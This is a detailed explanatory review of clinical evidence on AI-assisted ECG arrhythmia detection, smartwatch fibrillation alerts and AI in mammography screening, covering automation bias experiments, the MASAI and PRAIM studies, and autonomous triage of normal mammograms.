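The AI's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The gap was smaller for atrial fibrillation (99.1% against 90.5%) and largest for third-degree heart block, where the technicians found 53% of cases. The technicians missed about eight times as many arrhythmias as the AI in recordings of one or two days, and 18 times as many in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues think time pressure, information overload and the limits of the older software may explain part of the difference.

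### More false alarms for the physician

On these figures, replacing the technicians with the AI would prevent about 41 missed arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, 11 of them atrial fibrillation. The physician would have 97 more reports to read, a little over half of them false positives.

The AI produced 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording and the technicians produced 5, or about 168 and 70 per 1,000 two-week recordings. These totals are higher than those in the table, perhaps because one patient can have several false alarms, but by either measure the AI produces 2.4 times as many as the technicians. If a physician spent five minutes on each false alarm (an invented figure), the AI's 98 extra false alarms would take about eight hours per 1,000 patients. That is about 30 seconds per recording, almost certainly less time than a technician spends on one.

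The false alarms may do further harm by making physicians distrust the AI's correct reports. Only 27% of its reports of ventricular tachycardia were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians'. The study could not measure any such distrust, because it compared the AI's labels with the panels' and did not track how physicians used the reports.

Based on the sensitivity figures, the AI would lose its advantage on missed disease if physicians wrongly rejected about 19% of its correct reports, assuming they accepted every correct report from a technician. The junior doctors in Novotny's ECG experiment rejected 10% to 12% of correct suggestions, so the AI would probably keep its advantage.

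Physicians would also accept some of the false alarms. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) argue that false positives are generally not dangerous because the cardiologist can correct them, whereas a missed arrhythmia may never be found. But the primary care doctors in Kronoberg accepted nearly half of the computer's false diagnoses. If physicians accepted the same share of the false reports of fibrillation here, about 12 patients per 1,000 would get a false diagnosis with the AI and about 7 with the technicians. The AI would therefore lead to five or six more false diagnoses but 11 fewer missed cases. Cardiologists would probably accept a smaller share of the false reports than the primary care doctors did.

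### Weaknesses of the study

Johnson and colleagues consider AI-only analysis safe, partly because it meets the benchmarks for a blood test that doctors use to rule out heart attacks. Those benchmarks are a positive predictive value of 70% and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) of 99%. The technicians also meet both, with 82.7% and 99.1%, even though they missed nearly one in five critical arrhythmias. When a disease is uncommon, most negative results are correct even if the reader misses many of the people who have it, so negative predictive value is a weak test of safety.

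The study also compared DeepRhythmAI with technicians who used older software. No technician worked with DeepRhythmAI, so the study did not measure what a technician would add to it. A technician who reviewed only the AI's selections could remove many false alarms before they reached the physician, but might also remove some real arrhythmias and could not recover any that the AI had left out.

Arrhythmias that both the AI and the technician missed never entered the sample. If the two erred independently, the counts imply about 0.8 such arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, which would raise the AI's misses from 3.2 to 4.0. The true number missed by both is probably higher, because a noisy or faint signal is hard for both to read. These arrhythmias would add equally to the technicians' misses, so the AI would still have missed fewer.

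Medicalgorithmics, which makes both the AI and the recorder, provided the study's technology, data curation and statistical analyses. Three of the authors were its employees and a fourth used to be. The former employee and two of the three employees wrote the script that selected the strips. Linda Johnson, who led the study, receives consulting fees from the company and carried out the analyses with one of its employees. According to the paper, she designed the study independently before receiving any fees, but its list of contributions also names company staff as designers.

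The study had some safeguards. Its steering committee included no company employees, and the company suggested no changes to the draft. Lund University lists three Swedish research funders, none of them the manufacturer. Several other authors have received fees or grants from companies that sell anticoagulants, which doctors prescribe more often when they find more fibrillation. The gap in misses is so large that these ties are unlikely to explain it, but a study by an independent group would be more convincing, especially on false alarms.

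### Smartwatch alerts

A smartwatch can also select which heart rhythms a clinician sees. It measures the pulse with a light sensor on the wrist and alerts the wearer if the rhythm suggests atrial fibrillation. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues describe an early version of the Apple Watch algorithm, which checked one minute of the pulse every two hours. If the pulse was irregular, the algorithm checked every 15 minutes and sent an alert once five of six samples were irregular. A single episode would have to last about an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. Apple has not published the details of later versions.

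The FDA authorised the feature in 2018 as a device that is "not intended to provide a diagnosis". Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use* tells wearers that a medical professional should review every alert, and that the absence of an alert does not rule out disease. The watch is therefore nominally an assistive tool, but a clinician becomes involved only if the watch sends an alert and the wearer acts on it.

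In Apple's own test, the watch alerted 124 of 140 people with fibrillation and 2 of 292 people without it. About a third of the people tested had the condition, a far higher share than in the general public. If 1% of wearers had it, the same rates would produce about nine correct alerts and seven false ones per 1,000 wearers.

The Apple Heart Study shows how the confirming step can fail. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 2,161 of the study's 419,297 participants received an alert. They were offered a video or phone consultation and an ECG patch to wear for up to a week, but only 450 returned a patch with usable data. The patches showed fibrillation in 34% of these participants, but when an alert came while a participant was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed fibrillation 84% of the time. Because fibrillation can come and go, a patch recording without it does not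 prove that an earlier alert was false.

A more recent Dutch trial, EQUAL, included the confirming step in the service. HealthDay's *Smartwatch-Based Screening Improves Detection of New-Onset A-Fib* (2026) reports that the researchers gave watches to 219 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke, and that an independent team reviewed their ECGs within 24 hours. After six months, doctors had diagnosed fibrillation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.3% of those who received standard care. Two of the researchers disclosed ties to Apple, which lent the watches. Galaxus' *Apple Watch beats standard care*, an article in a retailer's magazine, reports that 72 participants had alerts and that 21 of them had fibrillation. If that is right, about 70% of the people with alerts had extra tests without a diagnosis, but the source is too weak to rely on the exact figure much.

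Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues estimate that a week of follow-up ECG monitoring for everyone who gets an alert would produce 31 million days of recordings worldwide. They suggest limiting long-term monitoring to wearers at high risk of stroke or heart failure and having AI alone analyse the recordings. At DeepRhythmAI's error rate, about 8% of the week-long recordings would produce a false positive, compared with 3% if technicians read them. Under this proposal, a physician would see only what two AI systems in a row had selected, and could not recover a case that either had missed.

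Such misses matter most for people at high risk. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial in patients with a recent stroke. The watches could detect fibrillation, but their sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

It is less clear whether finding more fibrillation prevents strokes. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) describes a trial in which implanted monitors found fibrillation in 31.8% of patients, compared with 12.2% under usual care, and more than doubled anticoagulant use. Strokes and other blockages from clots occurred in 4.5% of the monitored patients and 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A Swedish programme that screened people aged 75 and 76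 with a handheld ECG did reduce a combined measure of stroke, other clots, bleeding and death. Many people who buy smartwatches are much younger, and their risk of stroke may be too low for anticoagulants to help, even when the alert is correct.

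## Mammograms read with AI marks: a planted-error experiment and a trial of 105,934 women

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI can see everything the software analysed, unlike a physician who receives a few strips from a two-week heart recording. If the AI fails to mark a visible tumour, the radiologist can still find it, but that depends on how carefully he or she examines the unmarked parts of the image.

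### Screening, double reading and the BI-RADS scale

Screening mammography looks for breast cancer in women who mostly have no symptoms. Sweden, where much of the evidence comes from, invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years. A radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast, and radiologists decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. In ordinary Swedish screening, they recall about 19 of every 1,000 women and find cancer in five.

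European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden, two radiologists settle difficult cases at a consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a modest gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

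Double reading still misses cancers. When experts re-examine the last screening mammogram of women with interval cancers (those diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one), they see highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of cases. In the rest, the signs are faint or absent, so even a perfect reader could not have caught every interval cancer at screening.

Many radiologists grade their findings with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean a normal breast or a harmless finding, 3 is uncertain and usually leads to follow-up images, and 4 and 5 are suspicious enough for a biopsy. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not itself a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. A one-category error changes nothing for a woman if her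 doctor writes 2 instead of 1, but a 3 instead of a 4 could delay a cancer diagnosis by months.

Around 2000, American clinics began using first-generation computer-aided detection, software that marks mammograms, with poor results. Fenton and colleagues found in 2007 that clinics that adopted it detected more in situ cancers (those that have not spread into the surrounding tissue), 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms instead of 1.17, though this difference could have been chance. These clinics detected no more invasive cancers, which can spread. Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that American radiologists detected no more cancers with the software than without it. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

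### An AI that was wrong on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how readily radiologists follow a wrong suggestion. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

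The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the years of experience. The last column is a further calculation that combines the results for the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists (average experience) | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
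| Inexperienced (2.8 years) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (5.4 years) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (15.2 years) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the correct ones. The very experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they departed from correct ones almost as often as the beginners did.

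The inexperienced radiologists were especially easy to mislead when the AI suggested too high a category, an error that would send healthy women for unnecessary tests. They were also less confident in their own ratings, which the researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, said may have made them more likely to follow the AI.

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If that group would have rated half of the mammograms correctly unaided (an invented figure), each effect would be about 30 points. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions and the other 28.

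The scoring was also strict, because rating a case 5 instead of 4 counted as an error even though both lead to a biopsy. By contrast, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group of categories (1–2, 3 or 4–5).

A clinic would soon stop using an AI that got 30% of its suggestions wrong, but it isn't obvious which way this error rate distorts the result. Frequent errors should have put the radiologists on their guard, so they might check a more reliable system less carefully. The planted errors could also fall on easy images, whereas a real AI tends to fail on hard ones, where radiologists are less sure of their own reading. But the experiment may also overstate the harm, because no patient depended on the answers and there was no second reader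 or consensus meeting to catch a mistake. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not proof.

### Experiments with an unaided reading

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a real commercial AI and included the missing comparison. The study used 758 old screening mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists double-read the images and held consensus discussions, first without the AI and then, six weeks later, with its scores and marks. The study also recorded what the AI would have flagged by itself and what the hospital's radiologists had originally decided.

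| Who decided | Cancers missed, of 379 | False alarms, of 379 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Study radiologists without AI | 72 | 124 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 95 | 53 |
| AI alone | 118 | 15 |
| Original screening radiologists | 147 | 6 |

The radiologists' check on the AI reduced missed cancers from 118 to 95 and added 38 false alarms. But the same radiologists had missed only 72 cancers without the AI. The AI shifted their decisions towards its own on both measures.

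After seeing the AI's output, individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. Of the 168 women, 57 had cancer, although the other reader or the consensus discussion could still catch it. The readers were most likely to dismiss faint signs. One reader dismissed 29% of cases of architectural distortion, where the breast tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern, but only 8% of cases with calcifications, which are small and bright. Double reading an image took 13 seconds with the AI instead of 21.

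The radiologists probably wouldn't lose this many cancers in a real programme. Nobody had told them that half of the women had cancer, but they seem to have sensed that many did, and they became far more suspicious than the hospital's radiologists had been with the same images. The AI's threshold came from an earlier study, which had matched its specificity to that of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, so using the AI brought the study radiologists back towards an ordinary level of suspicion. Radiologists in a real programme start much closer to that level.

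The Nottingham experiment, in which ten readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed, also tracked the readers' eyes. AuntMinnie reports that on these cases their eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, for 0.54 and 0.56 seconds respectively. These differences are small compared with the loss of nearly half of the detections. One possible explanation is that the readers often looked at the tumour but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

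False alarms may be less harmful if readers can dismiss them. The Nottingham researchers suggest that manufacturers should make their AI less likely to miss a cancer, even if it then marks more healthy tissue. They also say the total number of marks shouldn't increase, but that would be hard to achieve. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

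### Attempts to reduce automation bias

Dratsch and colleagues proposed, but did not test, several safeguards, including showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

Showing a score is probably not enough to keep readers from following the AI's errors. Readers did so in both experiments, even though the AI in the Stockholm study gave every examination a score from 0 to 100 and the Nottingham tool printed a score beside each mark. The scores might still have helped a little, since neither experiment compared readers who saw them with readers who did not.

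Like a missing mark, a low score can mislead readers. In one Nottingham case, the AI put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores seem to have reassured them, and similar scores on a real tumour would presumably do the same.

Reading first without the AI barely helped in Pesapane's experiment, even though it gives radiologists an opinion of their own to defend. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainees who read first without AI and then again with it, suggests why they change their minds. Sometimes the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept the same BI-RADS category but became more confident in it,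 the main reason was trust in the AI. A second look with AI can therefore lead readers to abandon a sound judgement as well as to correct an oversight.

Training has had similar results so far. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Experience helps more, at least against false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, weak bulges in brain arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. But no hospital can staff every shift with its most experienced readers, and rejecting a false mark is a different skill from finding a tumour the AI didn't mark.

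The most dependable remedy is to hide the AI's result until both radiologists have finished, then use it only to send cases they cleared to a consensus discussion. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises, found that this design did better than ordinary double reading. But it saves no work, because two radiologists still read every mammogram.

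### How the MASAI trial used the AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, took nearly the opposite approach. Radiologists saw the AI's scores from the start, and the researchers hoped that the resulting bias would be useful. Germany's PRAIM study was larger but did not randomise women.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-western Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI, and the final analysis included all but 19 of them. Sixteen radiologists at one centre read the mammograms for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

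In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The designers had expected about a tenth of the women to score 10, but 7.2% did. The AI also marked suspicious spots, but only on examinations scored 8 or more, so that radiologists would not see marks on every image. Radiologists read each examination without the marks, then switched them on before making a decision.

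The risk score was visible in the work list and on the monitor throughout, so the first reading was not fully independent. Lång and colleagues wanted radiologists to know how likely cancer was before they looked. A low score would make them less inclined to raise a false alarm, and a high score would make them search harder. Knowing the score could also make them careless with the rare cancer that had a low one.

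For the most suspicious 1% of examinations, the radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, according to the trial's second report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

### Results for the two groups

The final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), covers two years of follow-up after screening. The table combines its results with those of the second report. The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have shifted each figure.

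| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |
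| False alarms | 772 | 765 | ratio 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, that saves about 970 hours of a radiologist's time. Detection rose even though more than nine in ten women in the group had no second reader, and radiologists would be expected to miss more cancers without one. The researchers were ready to stop the trial early if detection fell to 3 per 1,000.

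The main question was about interval cancers, because screening failed to catch them. The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a chosen margin worse than the standard one. *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's public registration, defined success as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The researchers accepted a margin this wide partly because the AI would save so much work.

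The trial narrowly met that standard. The ratio of 0.88 means 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the 20% limit. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers against 93 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the researchers say the trial was not large enough to show superiority, as Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced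 (38 against 48), or of the faster-growing types (43 against 59). The researchers present these three differences only as descriptive, and chance could account for each.

### Where the extra cancers came from

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two numbers would be about equal if every extra cancer would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 detected cancers and the other group had 355, although randomisation should have given the two groups about the same amount of disease.

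Some of the difference may be chance. Most of the rest must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harsher, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer is overdiagnosis, and it exposes the woman to unnecessary surgery.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of the common in situ type, which is the most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and it covered only one round of screening. If the AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women at the next screening.

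This also affects how to read the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity in the trial was the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. A programme that finds more slow-growing cancers will therefore score higher even if it prevents no interval cancers. The interval cancer rate doesn't have this weakness, but its change in the trial was not clearly distinguishable from no change.

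### How both results can be true

The experiments measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the results of a whole screening programme. The AI rarely misses a visible cancer in such a programme, so the programme can find more cancers overall even if radiologists do worse on those the AI has missed.

AI marks can help a screening programme find more cancers overall, yet leave women whose tumours the AI misses worse off than they would have been without it. Here is an example with partly invented numbers. In MASAI's AI group, about eight women in every 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or within two years. Suppose the AI marks six of these cancers and misses two that a radiologist could see. Radiologists with the Nottingham readers' sensitivity would find 1.4 of the two without AI but only 0.8 with it, a loss of about 0.6. If the marks raise detection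 of the other six from 70% to 90%, the gain is 1.2, so the programme finds about 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

In Dratsch's experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, or 300 per 1,000, and the researchers reported those cases separately. In a trial like MASAI, cases with wrong suggestions are mixed in with all the others.

False flags, however, are common in real screening too. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 2,875 in the AI group had a score of 10. Screening found cancer in 208 of them and none in the other 2,667. Radiologists recalled 208 of those 2,667 women and cleared the rest, so they corrected about 92% of the AI's false flags, if a score of 10 counts as a flag. That is much better than any group did with the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment.

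The form of the AI's output may explain much of the difference. A score of 10 meant roughly a one in 14 chance of cancer, so radiologists expected most women with that score to be healthy. A suggested BI-RADS category is a complete answer, and a radiologist who rejects it has to decide that the AI is wrong. MASAI's radiologists also had a second reader and a consensus meeting for cases that scored 10.

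Some of the cleared women may have had cancer. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. Clearing such a woman would be a wrongful override, but the published recall figures do not separate wrongful overrides from correct dismissals.

### Questions that would need another trial

In MASAI, most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, the reader knew the risk score, and the more suspicious images were marked. The trial can't show which of these changes produced the extra detections. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, offers a partial answer because it took place in a programme with one reader per mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, the detection rate in that study was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly.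 AI support therefore seems to help a single reader, although AI-STREAM was not randomised.

MASAI also does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's misses. To measure automation bias, the researchers would need to know how often radiologists without AI find the cancers that the AI scores low, and they never ran the AI on the control group's images. But they have stored the trial's mammograms for later analysis. If they ran the same version of the AI on the control images, they could compare how many low-scoring cancers each group of radiologists found.

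The result may also change with time. Detection in the AI group was 20% higher than in the control group in the first report and 29% higher in the second. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more. Some added trust is desirable, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance as evidence of safety builds up. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and less experienced readers might become over-reliant sooner. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, so any over-reliance may show up in their interval cancer rates.

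MASAI had no autonomous arm. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial compared two ways of using radiologists. Jessie Gommers, who led the final report, says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. They are not evidence against it either, because the trial did not test AI without a radiologist.

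The first report does show that radiologists found few cancers among the women the AI scored as lowest risk. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had a score of 1 to 7, about three-quarters of that group. Radiologists read all of these examinations and found six cancers, about one in 5,000. If the AI alone had cleared these women, three-quarters of the group's examinations would have needed no radiologist, and up to six women would have had a cancer missed. Some of the six may have come in with a lump, which a radiologist would take into account but software that reads only the images would not.

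## Mammograms reported as normal with no radiologist

Since September 2026, breast screening programmes in Europe have been able to buy an AI certified to clear women by itself. Vara, a Berlin company, announced on 2 September that it had received a CE certificate for "autonomous triage". A medical device needs a CE certificate before its maker can sell it in the European Union. If the AI classes a mammogram as clearly normal, it can report the result without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads every other mammogram. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it doesn't apply to a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump.

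The certificate allows autonomous reporting but doesn't require it. National guidelines determine how a programme reads its mammograms, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch soon. In the weeks after the announcement, no programme seems to have adopted the new mode and no professional society seems to have responded to it. *KI in der Mammografie* (2026), an article in the German consumer magazine Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen, reports that the rule in June was still that AI should only support medical experts.

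The American radiology societies' earlier statement against autonomous AI explicitly covered software that identifies normal examinations (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). One reason they gave was that nobody had good criteria for showing that such software works equally well at different clinics.

### What replaces the radiologist

Vara relies partly on the task being narrow. The AI acts alone only when it reports a mammogram as normal. It never diagnoses cancer by itself, so a radiologist can still dismiss its false alarms, and the remaining danger is that it misses a cancer.

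A cautious threshold, which lets the AI clear only the least suspicious examinations, reduces that danger. In studies, this kind of sorting has removed 20% to 70% of examinations from radiologists' work, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. Vara's announcement gives no figure for the share that its certified system will clear.

The last safeguard is Vara's monitoring software, ATMON. It tracks recalls, cancer detection, changes in the mammography machines and daily performance signals, and it can return a site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that European law will require. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that an independent assessor, which Vara has not named, approved the product.

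### The PRAIM study

The main published evidence for Vara's AI is PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Stefan Bunk is the company's chief technology officer.

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 sites screened 463,094 women aged 50 to 69, and the analysis included 461,818 of them. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use Vara's viewer or ordinary software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist reported in Vara's viewer. Neither radiologist reported in it for the other 201,079.

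Vara's viewer put a "normal" tag on the examinations the AI rated least suspicious. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then called the images unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
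| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust the results because some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. These radiologists switched partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The switching left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The adjustment weighted the results by which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

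After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Several other analyses supported this finding, but a randomised trial would have needed less adjustment. The recall result depends even more on the adjustment, since the AI group had more recalls before it and slightly fewer after. The AI group had one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 was in situ, so overdiagnosis may account for some of the gain.

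The AI's alerts were a check on the radiologist. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

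### The examinations tagged as normal

In PRAIM, the AI tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, 56.7% of the total. Radiologists could still read these examinations and recall the women, and they found 45 cancers in this group. The study therefore did not test autonomous reporting, but it showed some of what radiologists find when they check the AI's normal results.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. Automation bias could explain the gap if the tag made radiologists less attentive. But they recalled 1.2% of the tagged women in the AI group and 1.1% in the comparison group, so they don't seem to have become less suspicious. The gap is also just small enough to be due to chance. The choice of software could explain it too, if radiologists who saw something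 worrying in a tagged examination switched to their usual viewer to report it.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations in the AI group. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Most of this benefit over ordinary double reading comes from the AI's help with the other examinations. If radiologists had that help and still read everything, detection would be 17.6% higher, so leaving the tagged examinations unread reduces the gain by 0.9 percentage points.

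A Spanish study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues came closer to testing the autonomous mode, with a different AI. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study included 31,301 women. It compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI alone cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000. The extra detections probably came from the AI's help with the examinations that radiologists did read, because clearing examinations without a radiologist can't add detections.

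### How many cancers the AI would clear

The table applies PRAIM's figures, without adjustment, to a programme that screens 100,000 women. The last two rows are rougher estimates, based on the German programme's record from 2011 to 2016, when screening found about 70% to 72% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

| Per 100,000 women screened | Number |
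|---|---|
| Examinations tagged as normal | 56,700 |
| Cancers found at screening | 624 |
| Cancers that radiologists found in women tagged as normal | 10 |
| False alarms that radiologists raised in women tagged as normal | 654 |
| Cancers that screening missed | about 250 |
| Missed cancers in women tagged as normal, if they are 40% of the total (an invented share) | about 100 |

On these assumptions, the AI would clear about 110 women who had cancer or would soon develop it. Radiologists would have found the cancer in about ten of them, or 13 at the comparison group's rate. In the earlier notation, *m* is about 0.9, because a cancer that the AI classifies as normal usually looks normal to radiologists too. Many of the other 100 or so cancers would have been faint or invisible at screening.

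The true number of missed cancers in the tagged group could be quite different. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to document the cancers found at screening but too short to count most interval cancers. Leaving those out makes any screening method look better. In the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, 0.64% to 0.71% of women had cancer in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, compared with 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that also counted interval cancers over one or two years.

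Clearing the tagged examinations unread would also spare 654 women a false alarm. Radiologists recalled about 68 tagged women for every cancer they found among them. Sparing those 654 women the anxiety and further tests would mean diagnosing ten cancers later. Whether that is right depends partly on how much worse the delay makes a cancer, which PRAIM did not measure.

The result also depends on how a programme reads the remaining examinations. In PRAIM, two radiologists read them, but Vara's certificate requires only one. A programme that cleared the normal examinations automatically and also dropped the second reader would be making two changes that PRAIM did not test.

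### What monitoring can catch, and when

Monitoring catches a problem fastest when it changes many scores at once. The median PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, or nearly 500 a week. If the AI normally clears 57% of them, chance would rarely move that share by more than five percentage points in a week. If a new machine made images look smoother and the share jumped to 70%, the change would be obvious within days, before anyone knew which women had cancer.

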